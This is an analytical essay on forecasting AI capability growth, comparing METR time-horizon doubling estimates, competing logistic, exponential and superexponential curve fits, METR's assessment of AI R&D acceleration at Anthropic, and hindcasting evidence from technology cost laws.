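By 20 February, METR's estimated doubling time for systems since 2023 had fallen again to 123 days, with a 95% range of 100 to 149, according to akimakimov in the personal blog *AGI Progress Journal*. The tasks had not changed since January, so this drop probably came mostly from new systems. Growth rose from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings per year with the new tasks, then to 3.0 with the new systems. About three-quarters of the apparent acceleration from 2.2 to 3.0 therefore came from changing the test.

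The blog also shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on the window. METR's doubling time for the whole series was 183 days at that point. Using only systems that set a new record, akimakimov calculated doubling times of 100 days since 2024 and 45.5 days over the previous six months. Over a year, those rates imply growth of about 4x, 13x and 260x. The last figure rests on a handful of releases and mainly illustrates the risk of using very short windows.

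METR kept adding systems to the chart until May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is within February's range, so the lower figure is not by itself evidence of a further speed-up. Their update also added new systems and much longer tasks at the same time, so we can't tell from the two estimates how much each contributed to the change. METR could separate the two effects by scoring the same systems on both sets of tasks, as it did in January.

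Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article described METR's original plot as showing a doubling every four months. That matches METR's estimates for systems since 2023, but the original study's main figure was seven months. A reader who took four months as the long-run rate would conclude that little had changed by November, instead of concluding from the seven-month figure that the growth rate had almost doubled.

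### How errors in human times affect the trend

All of these estimates depend on how long the tasks take people, which METR often has to guess. In the January task set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR also averages only the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis also covered failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' error ranges by 14%.

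The doubling time doesn't change, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. One such error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

Suppose the people who timed the long tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the short ones. METR would have recorded the long tasks as half their proper length, and the newest systems' time horizons would be one doubling longer than measured. Correcting this error would change a trend estimated over a short window more than one estimated over a long window. From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about ten times, so an eleventh doubling would shorten the doubling time from 7 months to 6.4. In a one-year window with three doublings,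 a fourth would shorten it from 4 months to 3.

### Two forecasts from one series

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt read METR's time-horizon series as doubling every 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought it plausible that systems would have reached eight hours by then, but GPT-5, the leading system, was at about two. He also noted that the faster growth might be a one-time bump from o3, with progress since then closer to the historical rate.

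He expected a doubling about every 170 days over the following two years. In doublings per year, that is equivalent to giving the 2025 rate a weight of about 42% and the historical rate 58%. The forecast now looks slow, but less so than the later headlines suggest. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes, a 170-day doubling time implies a horizon of about 7.5 hours in early February 2026. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours that month, but the estimate's range of 5.3 to 66 hours includes 7.5.

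On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave even more weight to the slow trend, forecasting a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. The table extends Opus 4.5's horizon from its release in November 2025 to the end of 2026, using METR's estimates from before and after the January revision.

| Window for the growth rate | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 26 hours | 45 hours |
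| Since 2024 | 62 hours | 124 hours |

Cotra's median forecast was close to the result of extrapolating the trend since 2023 on METR's old tasks. Two weeks later, METR published its revised test, and extrapolating the trend over the same period then gave 45 hours, above Cotra's 80th percentile of 40. The forecast could therefore be wrong because the test changed as well as because progress sped up.

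Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks. Cotra did not take its 12-hour estimate literally, but abandoned the January forecast because of the model's results on long tasks. Opus 4.6 had attempted 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, and had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December.

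Cotra's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. That is close to the 124 hours implied by the trend since 2024 on the new tasks, so Cotra had in effect switched from a longer window to a shorter one. Cotra also thought the growth rate might rise further, because people can usually split very long projects into shorter pieces.

Todd was less surprised by Opus 4.6 because he had already accepted that the trend had sped up since 2024. The model was slightly above the faster trend line at a 50% success rate, well within the error range, and on the line or slightly below it at 80%. The February result was strong evidence against the seven-month trend only for people still relying on it.

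### A jump or a steeper slope

Greenblatt's suggestion about o3 raises a problem that choosing a window can't solve, because a one-time jump and a faster growth rate can look the same over a short period. A jump raises every later value by the same proportion and leaves the growth rate unchanged, while faster growth raises later values by a larger proportion each month.

Suppose horizons had been doubling twice a year, and one year after some change they are 1.5 doublings above the old trend. Either a sudden jump of 1.5 doublings or a new growth rate of 3.5 doublings a year would explain this. After another year, horizons would still be 1.5 doublings above the old trend if there had been a jump, but 3 doublings above it if the growth rate had changed, so the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 2.8.

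Fitting a straight line across a jump overstates the growth rate. If the 1.5-doubling jump falls in the middle of a two-year window, the fitted rate is about 3.1 doublings a year, even though the true rate was 2 both before and after the jump.

To tell a one-time jump from a steeper slope, a forecaster needs several systems from soon after the change and several from much later. In this example, horizons six months after the change would be 1.7 times as long with a jump as with a steeper slope. METR's 95% range for a single system is often wider than that, so one measurement isn't enough to tell which happened. It also helps to compare models of similar size and to know how much computation went into each, since a developer can produce a jump by releasing a much larger model.

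If o3 had been only a jump, growth after it should have returned to a doubling about every 210 days. On the revised tasks, METR put o3 at 121 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes about seven months later. That is a doubling every 158 days, slower than the 2025 average but faster than the historical rate. Extending the comparison to Opus 4.6 shortens the doubling time to about 115 days. The error ranges are so wide that this is only suggestive, but it fits a jump at o3 followed by faster growth.

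Epoch AI found the same combination with more data. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, the best description was one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

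### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most recent evidence of a speed-up comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR took no payment, examined whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing.

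METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval describes the uncertainty within one analysis. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, barely any speed-up, to 2.9.

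Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to trust the Anthropic-only series over the combined one.

A ratio like 1.9 compares progress in a recent window with progress in a baseline window, so an unusually slow baseline can make ordinary progress look like acceleration. METR listed this among the ways its estimate could be too high. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter who redrew METR's graph gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year, and dividing by 1.9 gives a baseline of about 15. Epoch AI found that the best models from any developer improved by 15 points a year after April 2024 and 8 before.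 If the two scales are comparable, this rough check suggests that Anthropic's baseline was already fast by historical standards, which makes a slow baseline seem less likely.

The choice of baseline also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

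Anthropic's data could also contain a jump. The company introduced Claude Mythos above its Opus models in 2026, and Mythos scored far higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, and Mowshowitz argues that a jump alone cannot explain these. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

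A jump combined with a smaller speed-up is harder to rule out. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the points quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from using Mythos, raised the ratio to 1.69. These fits use only a few models, with large error bars, and dprkay had to guess which family some of the unnamed models belonged to.

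The same graphs show conflicting trends among Anthropic's models. When dprkay fitted the Opus models separately, they were gaining about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. If both trends continued, Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, so at least one line will probably change slope. Opus may be catching up because Anthropic can now train it on Mythos's outputs, in which case its gains would slow as the gap closed.

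Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the withheld material, which could help show whether Mythos was mainly a larger model or the product of faster research. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR itself did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

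Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. METR's staff saw more evidence than they could publish and still estimated a speed-up of about a factor of two. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain.

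## Steady, levelling-off or accelerating curves

After choosing an estimation window, a forecaster has to decide what kind of curve to draw through the points. METR draws an exponential through its time horizons. Other researchers have used much the same data to draw curves that level off within a year or two and curves that become infinite before 2030.

### The equations

The exponential equation can also be written with a growth rate, r, which equals 0.693 divided by the doubling time:

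y = y₀ × e^(rt)

A logistic curve has a ceiling, K, and reaches half of it at date m:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

The date m is the inflection point, when y gains the most units per month. A hyperbolic curve has no ceiling and becomes infinite at a date T:

y = C / (T − t)^k

Here C sets the level and k sets how sharply the curve bends.

An exponential grows at a constant rate r. A logistic curve grows at the rate r × (1 − y/K), which falls towards zero as y nears the ceiling K. A hyperbolic curve grows at the rate k / (T − t), which rises as t approaches T. Each doubling on a hyperbolic curve takes 2^(−1/k) times as long as the one before, which is half as long if k = 1 and 10% less time if k = 6.6. Economists have fitted hyperbolic curves to the history of world output.

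Suppose the time horizon is one hour today and is currently doubling every seven months. The table shows three curves that match both facts.

| | 28 months ago | 14 months ago | Today | In 28 months | In 42 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 20 hours | 3.4 min | 14.5 min | 1 hour | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Exponential | 3.8 min | 15 min | 1 hour | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| Hyperbolic, k = 6.6 | 5.9 min | 17 min | 1 hour | 37 hours | 720 hours |

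For past dates, the highest and lowest curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.7. That is less than the usual error on a single estimate, which METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, puts at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. Yet 42 months ahead, the hyperbolic forecast is 45 times the logistic one.

A logistic curve falls slowly below the exponential it started on. It is 10% below at 10% of its ceiling and 50% below, a factor of two, at the inflection point, which is halfway to the ceiling. With errors of the usual size, a single measurement couldn't reveal the levelling-off until the horizon was about that far along.

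A sharp enough bend in a trend shows up early, so the disagreement is about gentler bends. For example, Kwa and colleagues tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbolic curve to their data from 2019 to 2025, and both fitted poorly.

### Fit and extra parameters

Adding a parameter to a curve can't make its best fit worse, so statisticians penalise extra parameters when they compare curves. The two best-known penalties are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

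AIC = 2q − 2 ln L

BIC = q ln n − 2 ln L

Here q is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. With 15 data points and errors of roughly constant size, an extra parameter has to cut the sum of squared errors by about 12% to improve the AIC, and by about 17% to improve the BIC.

AIC estimates how well a curve would predict new data produced the same way as the old. BIC approximates how probable each curve is, given the data. Neither tests a curve's forecasts beyond the last observation. In the example above, the three curves barely differ before today, so no penalty could identify the right one.

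Kwa and colleagues made a similar judgement without a formal score. They had only 12 frontier models, and a two-parameter exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They thought a curve with more parameters would probably fit the noise. That is a good reason to use an exponential as the default, but it is not evidence that growth will stay exponential.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared four curves more formally. Moss estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system together, then let ability follow a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve with a ceiling. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in time horizon. Moss scored the curves by how well they predicted observations left out of the fit, and all four did about equally well. Their forecasts of the 50%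 horizon were much further apart:

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The three curves without a ceiling give dates that differ by ten months for the nearer threshold and by more than two and a half years for the further one. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a particular date. The data hardly changed the range of dates Moss had assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about that date.

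Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the comparison left out systems from before 2024, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole history best. When Moss added the older systems, the scores moved even closer together, but the longer series had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

### A logistic fit to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the best-known argument for a levelling-off in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February. They were responding to METR's suggestion that a logistic fit would put the inflection point far in the future. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, by minimising the mean squared error. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint.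 The mean squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

If the errors are in minutes, as their size suggests, the logistic curve typically missed by 5 minutes and the exponential by 18. The AIC would favour the logistic curve by about 36 points, and statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as decisive. But this comparison suits only the logistic curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

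On the raw scale, the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes is about 14 minutes, while a tenfold overestimate of GPT-2's two-second horizon is only 18 seconds. When the errors are squared, the one on GPT-5 counts about 2,000 times as much.

On the raw scale, a curve can miss the short horizons of early models by a large factor with little effect on the mean squared error. A rough reconstruction uses a logistic curve with its inflection on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of four hours, drawn through the 39 minutes that METR measured for o1 in December 2024. That curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 10 seconds, whereas METR's data put it at about 4 minutes. It gives GPT-2 far less than a thousandth of a second. The miss on GPT-4 adds only about 1 to the mean squared error, and the miss on GPT-2 adds almost nothing.

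A logarithmic scale suits these data better because METR's errors are proportional to the size of the estimate. An estimate that is off by a factor of two might be wrong by seconds for GPT-2 and by hours for a recent model. Least squares on the raw scale assumes that an error of 10 minutes is equally likely for both.

The raw scale also explains where the inflection point landed. Measured in minutes, horizons rose in a fairly straight line from late 2024 to late 2025. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best fit puts that point in this period. Ge and colleagues also describe the recent points as the linear part of the curve. It is hard to estimate the height of the ceiling from a straight stretch.

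They acknowledge both main weaknesses, that they tested the curves on the data used to fit them and that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair. They said they aimed to show that a plateau is a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the goal stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

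The logistic fit implies a ceiling that later data can test. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. METR estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. If the curve was near those values at its inflection point in June, its ceiling is roughly four hours.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the implied ceiling. METR had added the model to its results page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. But the 95% range ran from under 2 hours to over 20, and the METR researcher who wrote the January note had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours, which is below the ceiling, or 6.5 hours, which is well above it.

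METR's February 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 12 hours, was harder to reconcile with the fit. METR had revised its tasks by then, which would raise the implied ceiling to between four and seven hours. Twelve hours is still far above that, although the low end of METR's range for the model, 5.3 hours, falls within it. Horizons kept growing after February, and METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time makes a plateau that began in 2025 unlikely.

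*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks this fit first in a "hall of fame" of premature S-curves. Second are the World Energy Outlook's solar power forecasts, which repeatedly predicted that annual installations would level off while they kept growing. Third are United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. Alexander picked these cases because they failed, so we can't tell from them how often such forecasts are wrong. They do show that knowing a trend must end someday helps little in predicting when.

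### Successive technologies

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a plateau. Their second model splits ability into two parts, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

Here h is the time horizon, B is base capability and R is reasoning capability, which is zero for models without reasoning. The parameters γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. B and R each follow their own logistic curve over time. Because the parts multiply, fast progress in reasoning can keep h growing after growth in B has slowed.

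The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves for B and R, and the mean squared error rose from 204 to 2,875. They took this as a sign that logistic growth was more plausible within their model. But setting γ₂ close to zero turns the exponential version into a plain exponential. METR's plain exponential had an error of only 340, so the exponential version could have done at least that well. It scored worse because Ge and colleagues fitted these models to success and failure on individual tasks but judged them by squared error in the horizon, so the scores partly reflect the mismatch between the two criteria.

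The forecast was also too low before its plateau began. If o3's 110-minute horizon had doubled every 207 days, METR's original rate, it would have reached about five hours by early February 2026, just below the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 result also counts against METR's seven-month exponential, which the second model was following at the time.

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which ability is the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Each curve adds about one unit to the growth rate until it reaches its inflection point, and soon afterward adds almost nothing. With three curves, the growth rate starts near 3, drops to about 2, then 1, and ends near zero. Ability must eventually level off because the product of a fixed number of bounded curves is bounded.

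On a logarithmic chart, growth in this simplified model slows from the first inflection point onwards, but METR's data have become steeper since 2024. A series of saturating technologies can produce steady or accelerating growth only if new ones keep joining.

Robert Ayres, an American physicist and economist, built a forecasting method on that idea in *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969). He plotted a general measure of performance, such as speed or efficiency, for several generations of technology on one chart. Each generation follows its own S-curve. The envelope curve is a line that touches the tops of these S-curves, and it can keep rising steadily while every technology beneath it levels off. Particle accelerators are a classic example. Individual designs reached their limits, but for decades physicists kept switching to new ones, and the highest energy they reached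 rose about tenfold every six to eight years.

Ayres argued that forecasters should extend the envelope, because someone who studies only the current technology will see its limits and miss its successor. But envelopes can level off too. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody had enough economic reason to develop something faster.

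The envelope also shows how much new technologies must contribute. If a new one arrives every three years, each must raise the attainable horizon about 35-fold to keep horizons doubling every seven months, or about 1,000-fold to keep them doubling every 3.6 months. If improvements arrive every six months, each needs to multiply the horizon by only 1.8 or 3.2, respectively. Steady growth can therefore come from rare breakthroughs or from frequent smaller advances.

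The shape of the past curve doesn't establish the assumptions needed to forecast either a plateau or continued exponential growth. Forecasters who expect a plateau must assume that reasoning is close to its limits and that nothing comparable will follow soon. Ge and colleagues say that their data can't settle this and leave the question to experts in the field. Forecasters who extend the exponential must assume either that current methods can improve much further or that replacements will keep arriving at the required pace.

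Alexander suggests a default for people who have no theory of what drives a trend. If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it lasts at least another *s* years is *a* / (*a* + *s*). If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, the trend was seven years old when Alexander was writing, which gives a 22% chance that it changes within two years. But the result depends on the start date chosen. If a new, faster trend began in early 2024, it was only about two and a half years old, and the chance of a change within two years rises to 44%. The rule also can't be used to predict whether the change will be a slowdown or a further speed-up.

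### Doublings that get easier

Some forecasters think time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out an influential version of this view in *Timelines Forecast*, which they published alongside the *AI 2027* scenario. They tried to estimate when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

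Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolated the 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They set the current doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run rate and the faster recent ones. Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%.

In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

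45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total stays below 45 months however large n becomes. If the count starts in March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. This is the hyperbolic curve from the table above, with k = 6.6.

Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years on tasks like METR's, which is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon would reach 10 years in April 2031, or in April 2028 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both dates leave out the model's other steps, such as AI speeding up its own development.

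Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons to expect acceleration. METR's early data already showed signs of faster growth since 2024. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can already plan and correct a month of work needs few new skills to manage two. They weren't sure this would also be true of AI systems.

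In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique. One objection was that the date of infinity doesn't depend on how capable AI systems are today. With these parameters, a system with a horizon of one nanosecond would also reach infinity in 45 months. The 10% reduction matters far more, yet the original model included no uncertainty about it. A reduction of 5% would move the date of infinity to September 2032, and one of 15% would move it to September 2027.

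titotal also argued that the data couldn't single out this curve. Two accelerating curves with three parameters each fitted METR's points almost equally well. One became infinite before 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then. The recent speed-up didn't settle the matter either, because a single switch to a faster exponential would also explain it.

The reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepted that many different curves fit the data and that the published argument for acceleration was underdeveloped. titotal had found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, and fixing it delayed the median date by about nine months. That fix, together with corrections prompted by another critic and some the project made on its own, moved Lifland's median under the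 simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

On the shape of the curve, though, the AI Futures Project concluded that 45% had been too low. Its first argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must become superexponential at some point if such a system is ever built. Kwa and colleagues make the same argument in METR's original study.

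This argument requires an infinite 80% horizon, which is possible only if the system succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length. If its success rate eventually falls below 80% as tasks get longer, the horizon is finite, even if the system does better than people at every length. The argument also leaves open when the acceleration begins. Steady doubling until the 2030s followed by a sharp rise would fit the argument as well as a 10% reduction starting in 2025.

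The second argument is that long tasks draw on a shared set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. A system that can handle a project of a thousand years should need little extra ability for one of two thousand years, whereas going from one minute to two may take new knowledge. If so, the curve that Nguyen and Fithian used to convert human time into difficulty should flatten at long durations. The curve is nearly straight from 30 minutes to about 30 hours, so there is no sign yet that doublings get easier. However, the argument is mainly about tasks that take months or years, and METR has none that long.

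titotal's other main complaint was that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards. The authors blamed the bug for most of this. After they fixed it, the superexponential version matched past horizons much better and the exponential version matched them worse. They called the good match lucky, since they hadn't checked it before publication, and they gave it limited weight because METR's early data combine three different sets of tasks.

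Results since then don't yet show which of the two shapes fits better. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of one hour in February 2025, the model's exponential version predicts 5.8 hours for the release of Opus 4.6 a year later, and the superexponential version predicts 6.8. Both are near the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6. An exponential with METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would be about a third below the superexponential curve after two years. After three years, in early 2028, the superexponential curve would be about 40 times as high as that exponential.

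## Choosing by past forecasting accuracy

When several curves fit the same data equally well, a forecaster can check which kind of curve has given the most accurate forecasts in the past. A single technology rarely has a long enough history to show this, so researchers test each kind of curve on dozens of technologies. Most of this work uses unit costs, such as the price of a transistor or of a watt of solar capacity, because costs are easy to compare across very different products.

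### How hindcasting works

In a hindcast, a researcher pretends to stand at some date in the past and forecasts years whose outcome is already known. Suppose the researcher has a product's yearly cost from 2000 to 2020. The test then runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting date, such as 2005, and hide all later data.
2. Fit each rule to the costs up to that date.
3. Use each rule to forecast the cost in every hidden year, from 2006 to 2020.
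4. Compare the forecasts with the hidden costs. Researchers usually take the difference between the logarithms, so that forecasting double the true cost counts the same as forecasting half of it.
5. Move the starting date forward a year and repeat until 2019.
6. Do the same for other technologies, then compare the rules' errors one year ahead, two years ahead and so on.

For this product, each rule produces 15 forecasts from 2005, 14 from 2006 and so on, for a total of 120. Fitting noise in the early data doesn't make a curve's forecasts more accurate, because the noise in the hidden years is different.

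### Six cost laws compared

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to test six laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer. The sample included every technology for which the researchers could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, and the longest series covered 39 years. Among the six were the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

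| Law | What determines cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worst at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Dropped for large, erratic errors |

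The Nordhaus law fitted the early data well but forecast badly. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so almost any split of the fall in cost between them can fit the data. A wrong split doesn't harm the forecasts until the relationship between the two changes. Nagy and colleagues suspect that the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen law did worse at long-range forecasts for a similar reason, since it also has an extra parameter.

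The gaps between the other laws were small. Moore's law did worse than Wright's at long range, but the difference was only borderline significant. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws, so the choice of law mattered much less than whether the product was a predictable one, such as beer or aluminium.

Errors grew steadily as forecasts extended further into the future. Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

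### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth in error. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the logarithm of the price changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock nₜ. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises this year's price by 10%, every later price is also 10% higher than it would have been. Forecasters who fit a straight line instead usually assume that a shock disappears and the price returns to the line.

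To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the last *m* changes. The expected squared error is

E[(ε/K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

E means the average over many forecasts, ε is the gap between the actual and forecast logarithm of cost, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same *m* changes. The term τ comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which applies to every year of the forecast. The fraction in front allows for the uncertainty in estimating K from few observations, and the formula works only when *m* is greater than 3.

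The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Using 5 yearly changes | Using 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This appears to be because shocks are correlated from one year to the next, so a year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another. Adding this correlation to the formula brought the predicted errors into line with the real ones.

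Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast illustrates how the formula gives a probability. They had 33 yearly changes in solar module prices up to 2013, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. The logarithm of price was expected to fall by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7 by 2030, which would bring the price down to 18% of its 2013 level. The typical error, allowing for correlation between years, was about 1.03. The forecast would have to miss by at least 1.65 typical errors for the price not to fall at all, which has a probability of about 5%.

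When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window in these hindcasts from 4 yearly changes to 16, forecast errors fell about as much as they would if the underlying rates never changed. Some of the technologies had structural breaks, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make short windows better on average. This is a good reason to start from the long-run trend when nothing else is known, but a weaker reason to ignore a particular break that later data have confirmed, as happened with METR's time horizons.

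Starting from the latest observation also worked better than starting from a fitted line, especially at short range. This finding applies less well to METR's time horizons. Prices are fairly easy to measure, so an unusual price is probably real, but METR's estimates for single AI systems are much less precise. A forecast that starts from the newest system's estimate would carry its measurement error into every later year.

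### Why Moore's law and Wright's law agree

Moore's law makes progress depend on the calendar and Wright's law makes it depend on how much people produce, yet their forecasts are nearly the same. Devendra Sahal explained why in 1979. Suppose that cost C falls exponentially at rate *a* while cumulative production X grows exponentially at rate *g*:

C = C₀ × e^(−at)

X = X₀ × e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(X/X₀)/g. Putting this into the first equation removes time:

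C = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−a/g)

This is Wright's law with the exponent a/g. As long as production grows at rate *g*, both laws describe the same cost path, so they fit any amount of cost data equally well.

They separate when the growth of production changes. If cumulative production starts growing at a new rate *h*, Moore's law still has cost falling at rate *a*, but under Wright's law it falls at a × h/g. After t years, Wright's forecast divided by Moore's is

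e^(a(1 − h/g)t)

Suppose a product's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and the doubling time, which has been two years, lengthens to four. Under Moore's law, cost keeps falling 20% every two years, so after eight years it is 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its starting level. Under Wright's law, cost falls 20% only twice in that time, to 64%. If the doubling time had shortened to one year instead, Moore's law would still give 41%, but Wright's law would give 17%.

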